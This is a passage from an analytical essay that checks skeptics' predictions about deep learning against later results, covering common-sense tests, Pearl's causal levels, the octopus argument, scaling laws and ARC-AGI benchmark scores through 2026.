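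Marcus and Davis then found new failures in GPT-3, and argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that its grasp of the world was often badly off. Given a story in which someone absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another story, it had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists all 157 of their tests, of which GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the questions to be hard and dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. The tests show that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but not how often it would make them in ordinary use.

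In 2022 Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the questions that earlier models had failed, and reported the results in *My Bet*. He concluded that particular failures tend to disappear within a year or two, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures could reveal improvement but not deterioration. They tested 80 questions from their full list. On one about frogs on a log, the old version had given the correct answer, seven, and the new version answered five.

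| Questions | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | 5 to 7 right |
| 6 that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 version | 4.5 out of 6 |
| Full list, 157 tests | GPT-3, 2020 version | 45% right, 10% flawed |
| Full list, 80 tests | GPT-3, 2022 version | 50% right, 10% flawed |
| Alexander's 15 | GPT-4, 2023 | 15 right |

The objection was sound, and a rise from 45% to 50% in two years was weak evidence that models would soon have common sense. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid its predecessor's mistakes. He thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world.

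GPT-4 then answered all fifteen of Alexander's questions correctly, according to *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*. The questions were well known by then, and commenters suspected they were in the training data. One commenter reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. The harder questions on the 2022 list are also easy for models now. One described a photograph of Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 dated it to 1928 or later. A current model answers that the photograph can't be genuine.

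Models took longer to do well on trick questions. When SimpleBench, a collection of everyday puzzles with misleading details, was released in 2024, people averaged 84% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76%. The claim that deep learning can't produce common sense has proved wrong, though models can still make silly mistakes.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

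Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, had a mathematical argument about causes. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he divided questions into three levels:

- **Seeing:** P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x happened.
- **Doing:** P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone steps in and makes x happen.
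- **Imagining:** P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

The levels are still standard. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches the level of seeing with ordinary training on data, and the level of doing with multi-armed bandits, which are programs that try out options and learn from the rewards. According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

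An invented example shows why. Half the patients in a hospital have a high fever. Of those with a fever, 80% take a certain drug. Of the others, only 20% do. These are the recovery rates:

| | No high fever | High fever |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 90% | 50% |
| Did not take it | 80% | 40% |

Someone who only compares those who took the drug with those who didn't will think it harmful, because most who took it had a fever:

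P(recovery | drug) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

P(recovery | no drug) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%

To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, you have to weight the two groups by their share of all patients. In general, where z is the condition that affects both the treatment and the outcome:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

This gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% with the drug and 60% without it, so the drug helps.

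But that formula is right only if the fever came first and influenced who took the drug. If the drug instead causes the fever, and nothing else affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, then the fever is part of the drug's effect and the correct comparison is 58% with 72%. The hospital's records could be identical in both cases, so a million more records of the same kind would not help us tell whether the drug causes the fever.

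Questions about what would have happened are harder still. Suppose Ann had a fever, then took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? Say a perfect experiment shows that the drug raises recovery among feverish patients from 40% to 50%. If the drug never harms anyone, 80% of those who recovered on it would have recovered without it. But if it cures some patients and prevents others from recovering, the figure could be as low as zero. Telling which is true requires knowing how the drug works.

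### Why text changes the case

Pearl wrote that the effects of actions "cannot be inferred from passive observations alone, regardless of how big the data." This is a theorem about records like the hospital's when no further assumptions are made about causes, and it applies to any neural network. He also said that learning machines working purely statistically could not serve as the basis for human-level AI. That conclusion also assumes that their data contains nothing about causes except such records.

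The theorem rules out only discovering a drug's effect from observational records alone, and language models are trained on more than such records. A medical textbook may state outright that a drug causes fever, or describe an experiment that showed it. A model that predicts text learns P(next words | previous words), which is a form of observation, but the words may describe interventions or imagined alternatives. The model can learn about the drug's effect from that text without running the experiment, just as someone who reads about a clinical trial doesn't have to repeat it.

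Pearl accepted this in an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, published as *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023). He said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for text that contains causal information. He had tried ChatGPT on an example from their book, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal and either shot alone would kill him. Asked whether the prisoner would be alive if one soldier had not fired, ChatGPT explained, with some prompting, that the other soldier's shot would still have killed him. Pearl graded this answer A+. He put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" because a chess program learns from the moves it tries, but he thought it could not infer anything about moves it hadn't tried.

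He did not think ChatGPT had a causal model, and he expected it to need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. This prediction is testable and much narrower than the 2018 claim.

Some papers still make the older claim. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that virtually all current language models are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". The theorem doesn't prove this, for the reason Pearl gave in 2023. The paper attributes any apparent causal reasoning to regularities in the training data rather than genuine understanding, but those regularities include explanations of what causes what.

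A model can also learn how to find causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents only to imitate an expert who experimented and then used the results. When allowed to act, the agents ran their own experiments and found causal links that had never appeared in their training. A comment on the LessWrong post *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that even a learner that never acts can get information about causes from records of what someone knew, what they decided to do and how it turned out.

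### Are language models causal parrots?

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues conjectured that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training data without having a causal model. They also found that the models they tested were weak even at reciting these facts.

Results from 2023 gave some support to both sides. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which variable caused the other in 97% of a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature. It also correctly answered 92% of a set of questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. But they found signs that it had memorized part of the set of pairs, and even without that, a model that only repeats its training text could do well on familiar facts. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey, reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were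 worse than specialized systems at identifying causal relations, but that people judged their causal explanations about as accurate as human ones.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues made memorization less useful with CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question includes the causal relations and probabilities needed to answer it. GPT-4 got 62% right, and 70% when a prompt led it through the steps of a causal calculation. These are weak scores, since guessing would get 50%. But GPT-4 did about as well when the variables had nonsense names as when they had familiar ones, which suggests it was not just repeating associations from its training data. On a separate benchmark, where models had to decide which causal claims follow from a list of correlations, seventeen models did little better than chance. Extra training helped until the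 researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, by Dettki, Lake and colleagues, compared language models with people at judging how likely one event was given others, in situations where two causes can produce the same effect. GPT-3.5's answers were often nonsensical, but those of the newer models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were often closer to the mathematically correct answer than people's were. The newer models still missed some of the subtler patterns, such as how far learning that one cause was present should lower the probability of the other. On the benchmark about correlations, a mid-sized reasoning model still did poorly in 2025. Pearl had long recommended causal graphs, and the model improved when it first wrote out an explicit graph of the relations itself.

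The parrot hypothesis explains some failures well, especially those that appear when someone renames the variables. But it does not explain correct answers about invented variables, and it fits poorly with agents that run experiments. Marcus's concern about causation has partly held up. He worried that a network could learn that height and vocabulary are correlated in children without representing that growth explains both. A language model can easily explain this, but a network trained only on measurements of children still couldn't infer it without further assumptions.

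Whether Pearl is right that language models will not lead to AGI remains unresolved, but he can no longer use the theorem to support this view. The page for *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 2026 episode of Sam Harris's podcast, lists the view among the subjects Pearl and Harris discussed.

### The ingredients and the two challenges

In 2016, Lake and colleagues proposed causality as one of several ingredients of human-like learning. They thought machines should have an early grasp of physics, for example that objects persist and don't pass through one another, and of psychology, meaning that people have goals and beliefs. They also thought machines should build new concepts out of parts, represent the causes behind what they observe, use earlier learning to learn faster, and do all this quickly enough to act.

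One of their two challenges used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After seeing a new character once, a machine should be able to recognize other examples, draw new ones, break the character into parts and invent similar characters. In 2019 Lake and two colleagues reviewed progress. On the recognition task, people had an error rate of about 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for Lake's own program, which builds characters from pen strokes, and 13.5% for a standard convolutional network. Another network reached 1.5% with a larger training set. But most researchers had worked only on recognition, and on easier versions of it, and no network came near human ability across all the tasks. In 2023 Victor Boutin and colleagues found that image generators had begun to close the gap with people at drawing variations on a single example, though their drawings were still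 less original.

The other challenge was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's early game-playing network practiced for 924 hours, compared with two hours for a professional games tester, and still scored less than a tenth as much. By 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 scored over 540,000 points, more than a hundred times the tester's 4,300, but it needed far more practice. With only two hours of practice, the data-efficient program EfficientZero scored about 300 points, and BBF, a 2023 program from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, scored about 2,400.

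Lake and colleagues also wanted a player that could take on a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible. High scores don't test that ability. The Frostbite experiments support their view of how efficiently people learn, but don't show that deep networks can't master the game.

Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested the other ingredients in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, first posted in 2023. They showed models pictures of block towers and asked whether a tower would stand, or what would happen if someone removed a block. Other pictures tested whether a model could infer what someone wanted. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images and text, and the other models could describe the scenes reasonably well, but they did worse than people on the physics and causal tasks and failed the psychology tasks.

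Later results depend heavily on how a network learns. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos in its own internal representation. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible (an object vanishing behind a screen, for example), and measured which clip its predictions fitted worse. It identified the impossible clip 98% of the time on one standard test, but only 62% on another. Training on a week's worth of video was enough to beat chance. Nobody had built in the idea that objects persist, so at least some of this knowledge can come from data. Meta researchers then released IntPhys 2, a test with more complicated scenes. In mid-2025 most models scored around 50% on it, which is chance, while people were almost perfect.

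Language models have done better on tests of psychological reasoning in words than in pictures. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on stories about false beliefs, hints and misdirection. GPT-4 matched or beat people on these, but did worse at recognizing when someone had said something tactless by accident. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) nevertheless argues from Pearl's work that language models can't understand other minds, because that takes causal knowledge they can't learn. The assumption that they can't learn it is weak, because the text they learn from is full of people explaining why other people did things.

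### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone could never be enough for understanding. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer A in B's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it has never connected words like "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

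Their argument depends on defining meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things speakers use them to convey. Understanding someone means getting from an expression e to the intent i behind it. A system trained only on text gets many examples of e but none of i, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation. They acknowledge that other data, such as pictures paired with text, could supply some of what is missing.

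In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 two prompts. It offered no useful advice to someone being chased by a bear with only sticks for defense, and it could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals". They wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text.

That prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, a pure language model in the paper's sense, added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80% when given a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorized most of the answers. Gwern tried both of the paper's questions on GPT-3 that year and got sensible replies. Current models give the standard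 advice about bears, which is not to run, and explain what the sticks are good for.

The octopus has a harder task than a language model in one respect, because it has overheard only two people, while a language model has read accounts of bear attacks and advice from park rangers. If the octopus had overheard all that too, it would be much less obvious that it would have nothing useful to say.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested how much of a world a neural network could reconstruct from text alone. They trained one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They could work out from its internal activity which squares held which player's pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves legal in the new position. So a sequence of symbols can contain enough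 information for a network to build a working model of what the symbols describe.

But nothing in the move lists connects the network's board with a wooden board on a table. Bender and Koller can say that the network has learned how the symbols relate to one another, not what they refer to. This is a serious philosophical position, but it applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020, because many current models train on images as well as text, and learn from running programs and seeing the results. Whether that gives them meaning depends on what counts as communicative intent, which philosophers dispute. The octopus argument has failed as a prediction of what language models would be unable to do. Its thesis about meaning is too vague to score, since a model could answer every question on a test correctly without refuting it.

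## Did progress hit the wall that skeptics predicted?

A skeptic can accept that networks learned more language, arithmetic and common sense than seemed likely in 2018, and still think the gains are about to end. Skeptics have predicted this, or something close to it, several times since 2012. Each prediction has a date, so readers can compare it with what happened in AI over the next two years.

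### Warnings from 2012 to 2018

In November 2012, a few weeks after a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, Marcus published *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) in The New Yorker. He argued that deep learning was only one part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines. He wrote that it lacked ways of representing causes, had no obvious way to make logical inferences, and would probably struggle with ideas such as "sibling". He was right about the next two years. Deep networks cut the contest's error rate from about 16% to 7%, learned some Atari games and began to translate sentences, but they made little headway on logic or causes. However, he had not predicted a halt. He introduced the idea of a wall in 2018, when he wrote that deep learning might be approaching one, "much as I anticipated earlier".

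In December 2017, Chollet remarked that vision and speech had entered diminishing returns. This was about right for the standard tests, and has remained so. The ImageNet error rate had dropped below 4% by 2015 and reached 2.3% in 2017, so there was little left to gain. In speech recognition, Microsoft had already matched professional transcribers on a standard set of phone calls. But the remark was a poor guide to deep learning as a whole, because the large gains then came in language. Google released BERT in October 2018, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019.

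Marcus's sentence about a wall is too vague to be judged right or wrong, but the more specific prediction that progress on his ten concerns would soon slow markedly without other techniques proved wrong within two years. By the end of 2019, ordinary deep networks with more training performed almost as well as people on the Winograd pronoun sentences.

Marcus also warned that if driverless cars disappointed, the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding, a new "AI winter" like the one that followed a damning British report in 1973. Driverless cars did disappoint for years, but no AI winter followed. The nearest thing so far was a fall in private AI investment in 2022 and 2023, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Even then, funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew about eightfold in 2023. This doesn't strictly disprove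 Marcus's warning, because he said only that a downturn could happen.

### What a scaling law is

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models get better at predicting text in a very regular way as developers use more computation to train them. If the model's size and its data grow in step with the computation, the relation is roughly

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. Suppose a training run that uses one unit of computation ends with a loss of 2.00. The formula then gives these figures for larger runs:

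| Computation | Loss | Gain over the previous row | Gain per extra unit of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | | |
| 10 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 0.17 | 0.00019 |

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by the same 11%, so a developer who can afford ten times as much computation every two years will see steady progress. But after each tenfold increase, an extra unit of computation lowers the loss by less than a tenth as much as it did before, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation. People who said that scaling was working and people who said that returns were diminishing were often describing the same curve.

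The curve also doesn't measure what a model can do. A loss of 2.00 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.42 means about 24%. The formula doesn't determine whether 24% is enough to solve an equation. A small gain can matter a great deal in a task with many steps, because errors compound, but finding out requires testing the model on that task.

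### The wall of 2022

Marcus made this gap between loss and understanding one of his main points in his 2022 *Nautilus* essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that predicting words is different from comprehending them, and that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law on computer chips arguably had. He thought deep learning might "already be running into scaling limits", citing research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

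Less than three weeks later, part of that evidence had another explanation. DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its new model, Chinchilla, was a quarter the size of its predecessor, Gopher, and was trained on over four times as much text with about the same amount of computation. On a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, compared with 60% for Gopher.

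GPT-4 came out a year after the essay. It scored 92% on grade-school math problems, up from 57% for GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had included some of that test's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. On a harder variant of the Winograd test, the score rose from 82% to 88%. The truthfulness results fit Marcus's account better. After pre-training alone, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common misconceptions, and most of the improvement came from later training on human feedback.

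Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning warned skeptics not to mistake "hurdles for walls". Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), replied that he had never predicted "no more progress of any sort on any problem whatsoever". He thought deep learning alone was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning and combining familiar parts in new ways. He also argued that overcoming previous problems didn't mean deep learning would overcome the next one, since past trends often end. This objection is sound, but it applies equally to anyone who infers a lasting limit from a run of failures.

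In March 2024, Marcus graded his own Nautilus essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked nearly every statement "still true" or pending and judged the article "right on the money". He would have softened the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them. Many of the statements, though, had little to do with whether progress had hit a wall. It was true that no radiologist had lost a job to AI, that the field was full of hype and that Elon Musk's robot was not yet a big business, but all of this could be true during very fast progress. He also wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, although Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020.

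His main conclusion was that large language models "on their own" were not the answer to AGI. Over the next two years, reasoning models arrived, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The two sides now argue largely about whether those systems count as language models on their own.

### Pinker and Aaronson

A few months after the Nautilus essay, Steven Pinker debated scaling with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Aaronson asked whether later versions of GPT could eventually do all the intellectual work people do. He noted that Pinker, Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

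Pinker separated two questions that people often confuse, the scientific one of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does and the engineering one of whether scaling is a good way to build better AI. A "no" to the first doesn't settle the second, just as aircraft don't have to fly the way birds do. He thought the engineering question was ill-conceived anyway, because he defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, which meant there were as many intelligences as there were goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than a wonder algorithm, and asked who would care whether the best driving program was also a good babysitter.

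The argument against an all-powerful intelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that each goal needs its own system. One language model now writes software, translates and explains tax forms, and developers did not build a separate system for each. Pinker also wrote that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief because it was designed to extend text, whereas people use language to express and perceive intentions. ChatGPT came out that November. By March 2023 two New York lawyers had filed a brief citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT, and a judge later fined them. People had started using such models for legal briefs, though the episode also supports the skeptics' warning about reliability.

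Pinker and Aaronson both admitted that the technology had surprised them. Pinker wrote that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. In a comment that the blog New Savanna reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), Aaronson said he had "utterly failed" to predict the deep learning revolution. The thesis that human-level AI would follow once computers had enough processing power had once struck him as one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He had argued that somebody would also have to work out what to do with that power, which might take centuries. This was the same objection as the complexity brake, though Aaronson had no attachment to symbols.

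### Did pre-training slow down?

The skeptics' strongest case comes from 2024 and 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Will scaling work?* as a dialogue between an invented Believer and Skeptic, and the Skeptic warned that developers would run out of good text within a year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet. By most estimates it took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, but many users found it only modestly better.

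OpenAI's own results show that more pre-training still helped a lot, but reinforcement learning helped far more for the money. On a 2024 competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o got 9% of the problems right. GPT-4.5, which had more pre-training, got 37%, and o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, got 87%.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that developers had done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, without any very large jump in ability. He had seen reasonable arguments for expecting models to handle eight-hour software tasks by August 2025, but the models fell well short. Even so, he estimated that progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate.

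One reading of this record is that the wall was real and developers found a way around it. Bigger training runs had become disappointing, good text was scarce, and progress picked up again only after a new idea, training models to reason at length. Chollet takes roughly this view. He wrote that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced the results of OpenAI's o3. A year later, ARC Prize (2025), the organization he co-founded, ranked reasoning systems on a par with the invention of large language models.

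The other reading is that one form of scaling took over from another. Reasoning models are still transformers that learn by backpropagation. When OpenAI introduced the first of them, o1, in September 2024, it reported that mathematics scores rose steadily each time it multiplied the computation spent on reinforcement learning or on thinking before an answer, which is the same general kind of curve as Kaplan's. GPT-4.5 is also less surprising than it seemed, since the formula predicts only an 11% lower loss from ten times the computation. Developers also kept working on pre-training. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, it credited work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, though it did not say how much each contributed.

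The second reading fits better, leaving aside for now the tools that some of these systems use. In 2018, Marcus drew several of his examples of deep learning's weaknesses from game-playing networks trained by reinforcement learning, so it is hard to treat reinforcement learning as separate from deep learning now. In 2022, he wrote that reinforcement learning would not suffice on its own. That may be true, but it went on to achieve a great deal when combined with pre-training. The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has therefore failed. The narrower claim, that bigger models and more text would not be enough, has partly held up. Pre-training kept producing gains, but they became so expensive that developers put much of their effort elsewhere.

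Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 essay. But Chollet had used it in 2017, in a remark that Marcus quoted.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet had a theory of why scaling would fall short, and he built a test for it. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. His test, now called ARC-AGI, is a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, the rule is to color yellow any area enclosed by green squares. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help much.

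For years language models did terribly on Chollet's ARC benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, while simple programs that tried many possible rules could reach 50%. In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, connects this remark with Chollet's complaint that the industry overindulged in large language models.

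Chollet partly changed his mind in December 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an early version of o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle at a cost of about $4,560 a puzzle. Paying a person to solve one would cost about $5. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen.

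Chollet's explanation was that ordinary language models store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits the prompt, but can't combine them into a new program. He thought o3 could do this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, presumably with a second model to judge them, though he acknowledged that this was speculation. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model R1, which used reinforcement learning without such a search. R1 scored about 15% on the same puzzles, far below o3 but about three times GPT-4o's score. At least some of the ability can therefore come from training alone, so Chollet's claim that "architecture is everything" went too far.

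Chollet still believed that scaling up the GPT models would not have been enough and that o3 was not AGI. He also expected o3 to score under 30% on the next version of the ARC test, which underestimated the difficulty. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3* reports early scores of 1% to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-4.5. The organizers had checked that the new puzzles were fair to people, and at least two members of the public solved each one without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

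The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. The table combines these early results with those in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Version | Early scores | Best score by late November 2026 |
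|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% for GPT-4.5, 1% to 2% for o3 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years before o3, but the third lasted less than six months. Chollet had forecast in February 2026 that the third version would last about a year. Commenters quoted this forecast in an online discussion where another commenter, intenex, argued that the newest result was probably "effectively AGI".

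Scores on the third version depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. OpenAI then got 38.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had scored 7.8%, by changing two settings available to any customer. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair as long as developers report them along with the cost.

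In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model decides to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treated this as a reason to discount the result. That seems too strong, because the second harness contains no solutions and no game-playing program, and people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The gap suggests that some of the very low scores earlier in 2026 came from models losing their reasoning between moves.

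ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. However, the best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted.

Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games used to test it have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of life lacks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. After o3, Chollet had proposed that AGI will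 have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, AGI had not arrived in 2026, because models still lost count of long rows of identical letters.

### Time horizons and the Epoch index

Two broader measures also show no sign of a wall. The research organization METR estimates models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported on November 20, 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 110 days. Greenblatt had put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

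The tasks are mostly software, and the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set with checkable answers, so the older and newer numbers aren't strictly comparable. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that GPT-6 could work independently on 12-hour tasks at 50% reliability but only on 70-minute tasks at 80%. A skeptic who cares about reliability can fairly prefer the 70-minute figure, though models couldn't have reached that a few years ago either.

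The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. It statistically estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the earlier trend. On November 17, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

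A point on this scale has no fixed meaning outside it, and a single number doesn't show how much a model's ability varies between tasks. A different choice of tests can also change the ranking. Pixel Magazine points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on an index from another firm, Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index adjusts for the computation used in training. Both could keep rising while each further gain takes several times as much computation as the last, so rising scores don't rule out a future slowdown if money, chips or electricity run short.

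## Did AI succeed by adding the symbolic tools skeptics asked for?

Many of the systems that beat the skeptics' forecasts combine a neural network with tools for running programs, searching the web or checking proofs. Marcus had said for years that deep learning would need this kind of supplement, and he now says events have proved him right. Whether they have depends on what he asked for and how much the tools contribute.

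### Marcus's programme

In 2018 Marcus proposed that deep learning handle perception, such as recognizing objects, and that symbolic systems handle inference and abstraction. He also thought building operations like a microprocessor's into neural networks could be extremely valuable.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus expanded this into a four-part programme. The first part was a hybrid architecture that joins networks to symbol manipulation. The second was a large store of abstract, often causal knowledge, such as the fact that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. He expected machines to learn most of this knowledge, because the Cyc project had spent thousands of person-years writing such facts by hand, with little success. The third was a way of reasoning with that knowledge. The fourth was cognitive models, his term for running records of the people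 and things in a situation, much as a video game tracks where each character is. Without something like these models, he wrote, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2".

He also counted Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids, the latter because he considered its search tree symbolic. So hybrids were already doing well when he predicted they would be needed, which makes the prediction less risky than it sounds.

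### Three meanings of "neurosymbolic"

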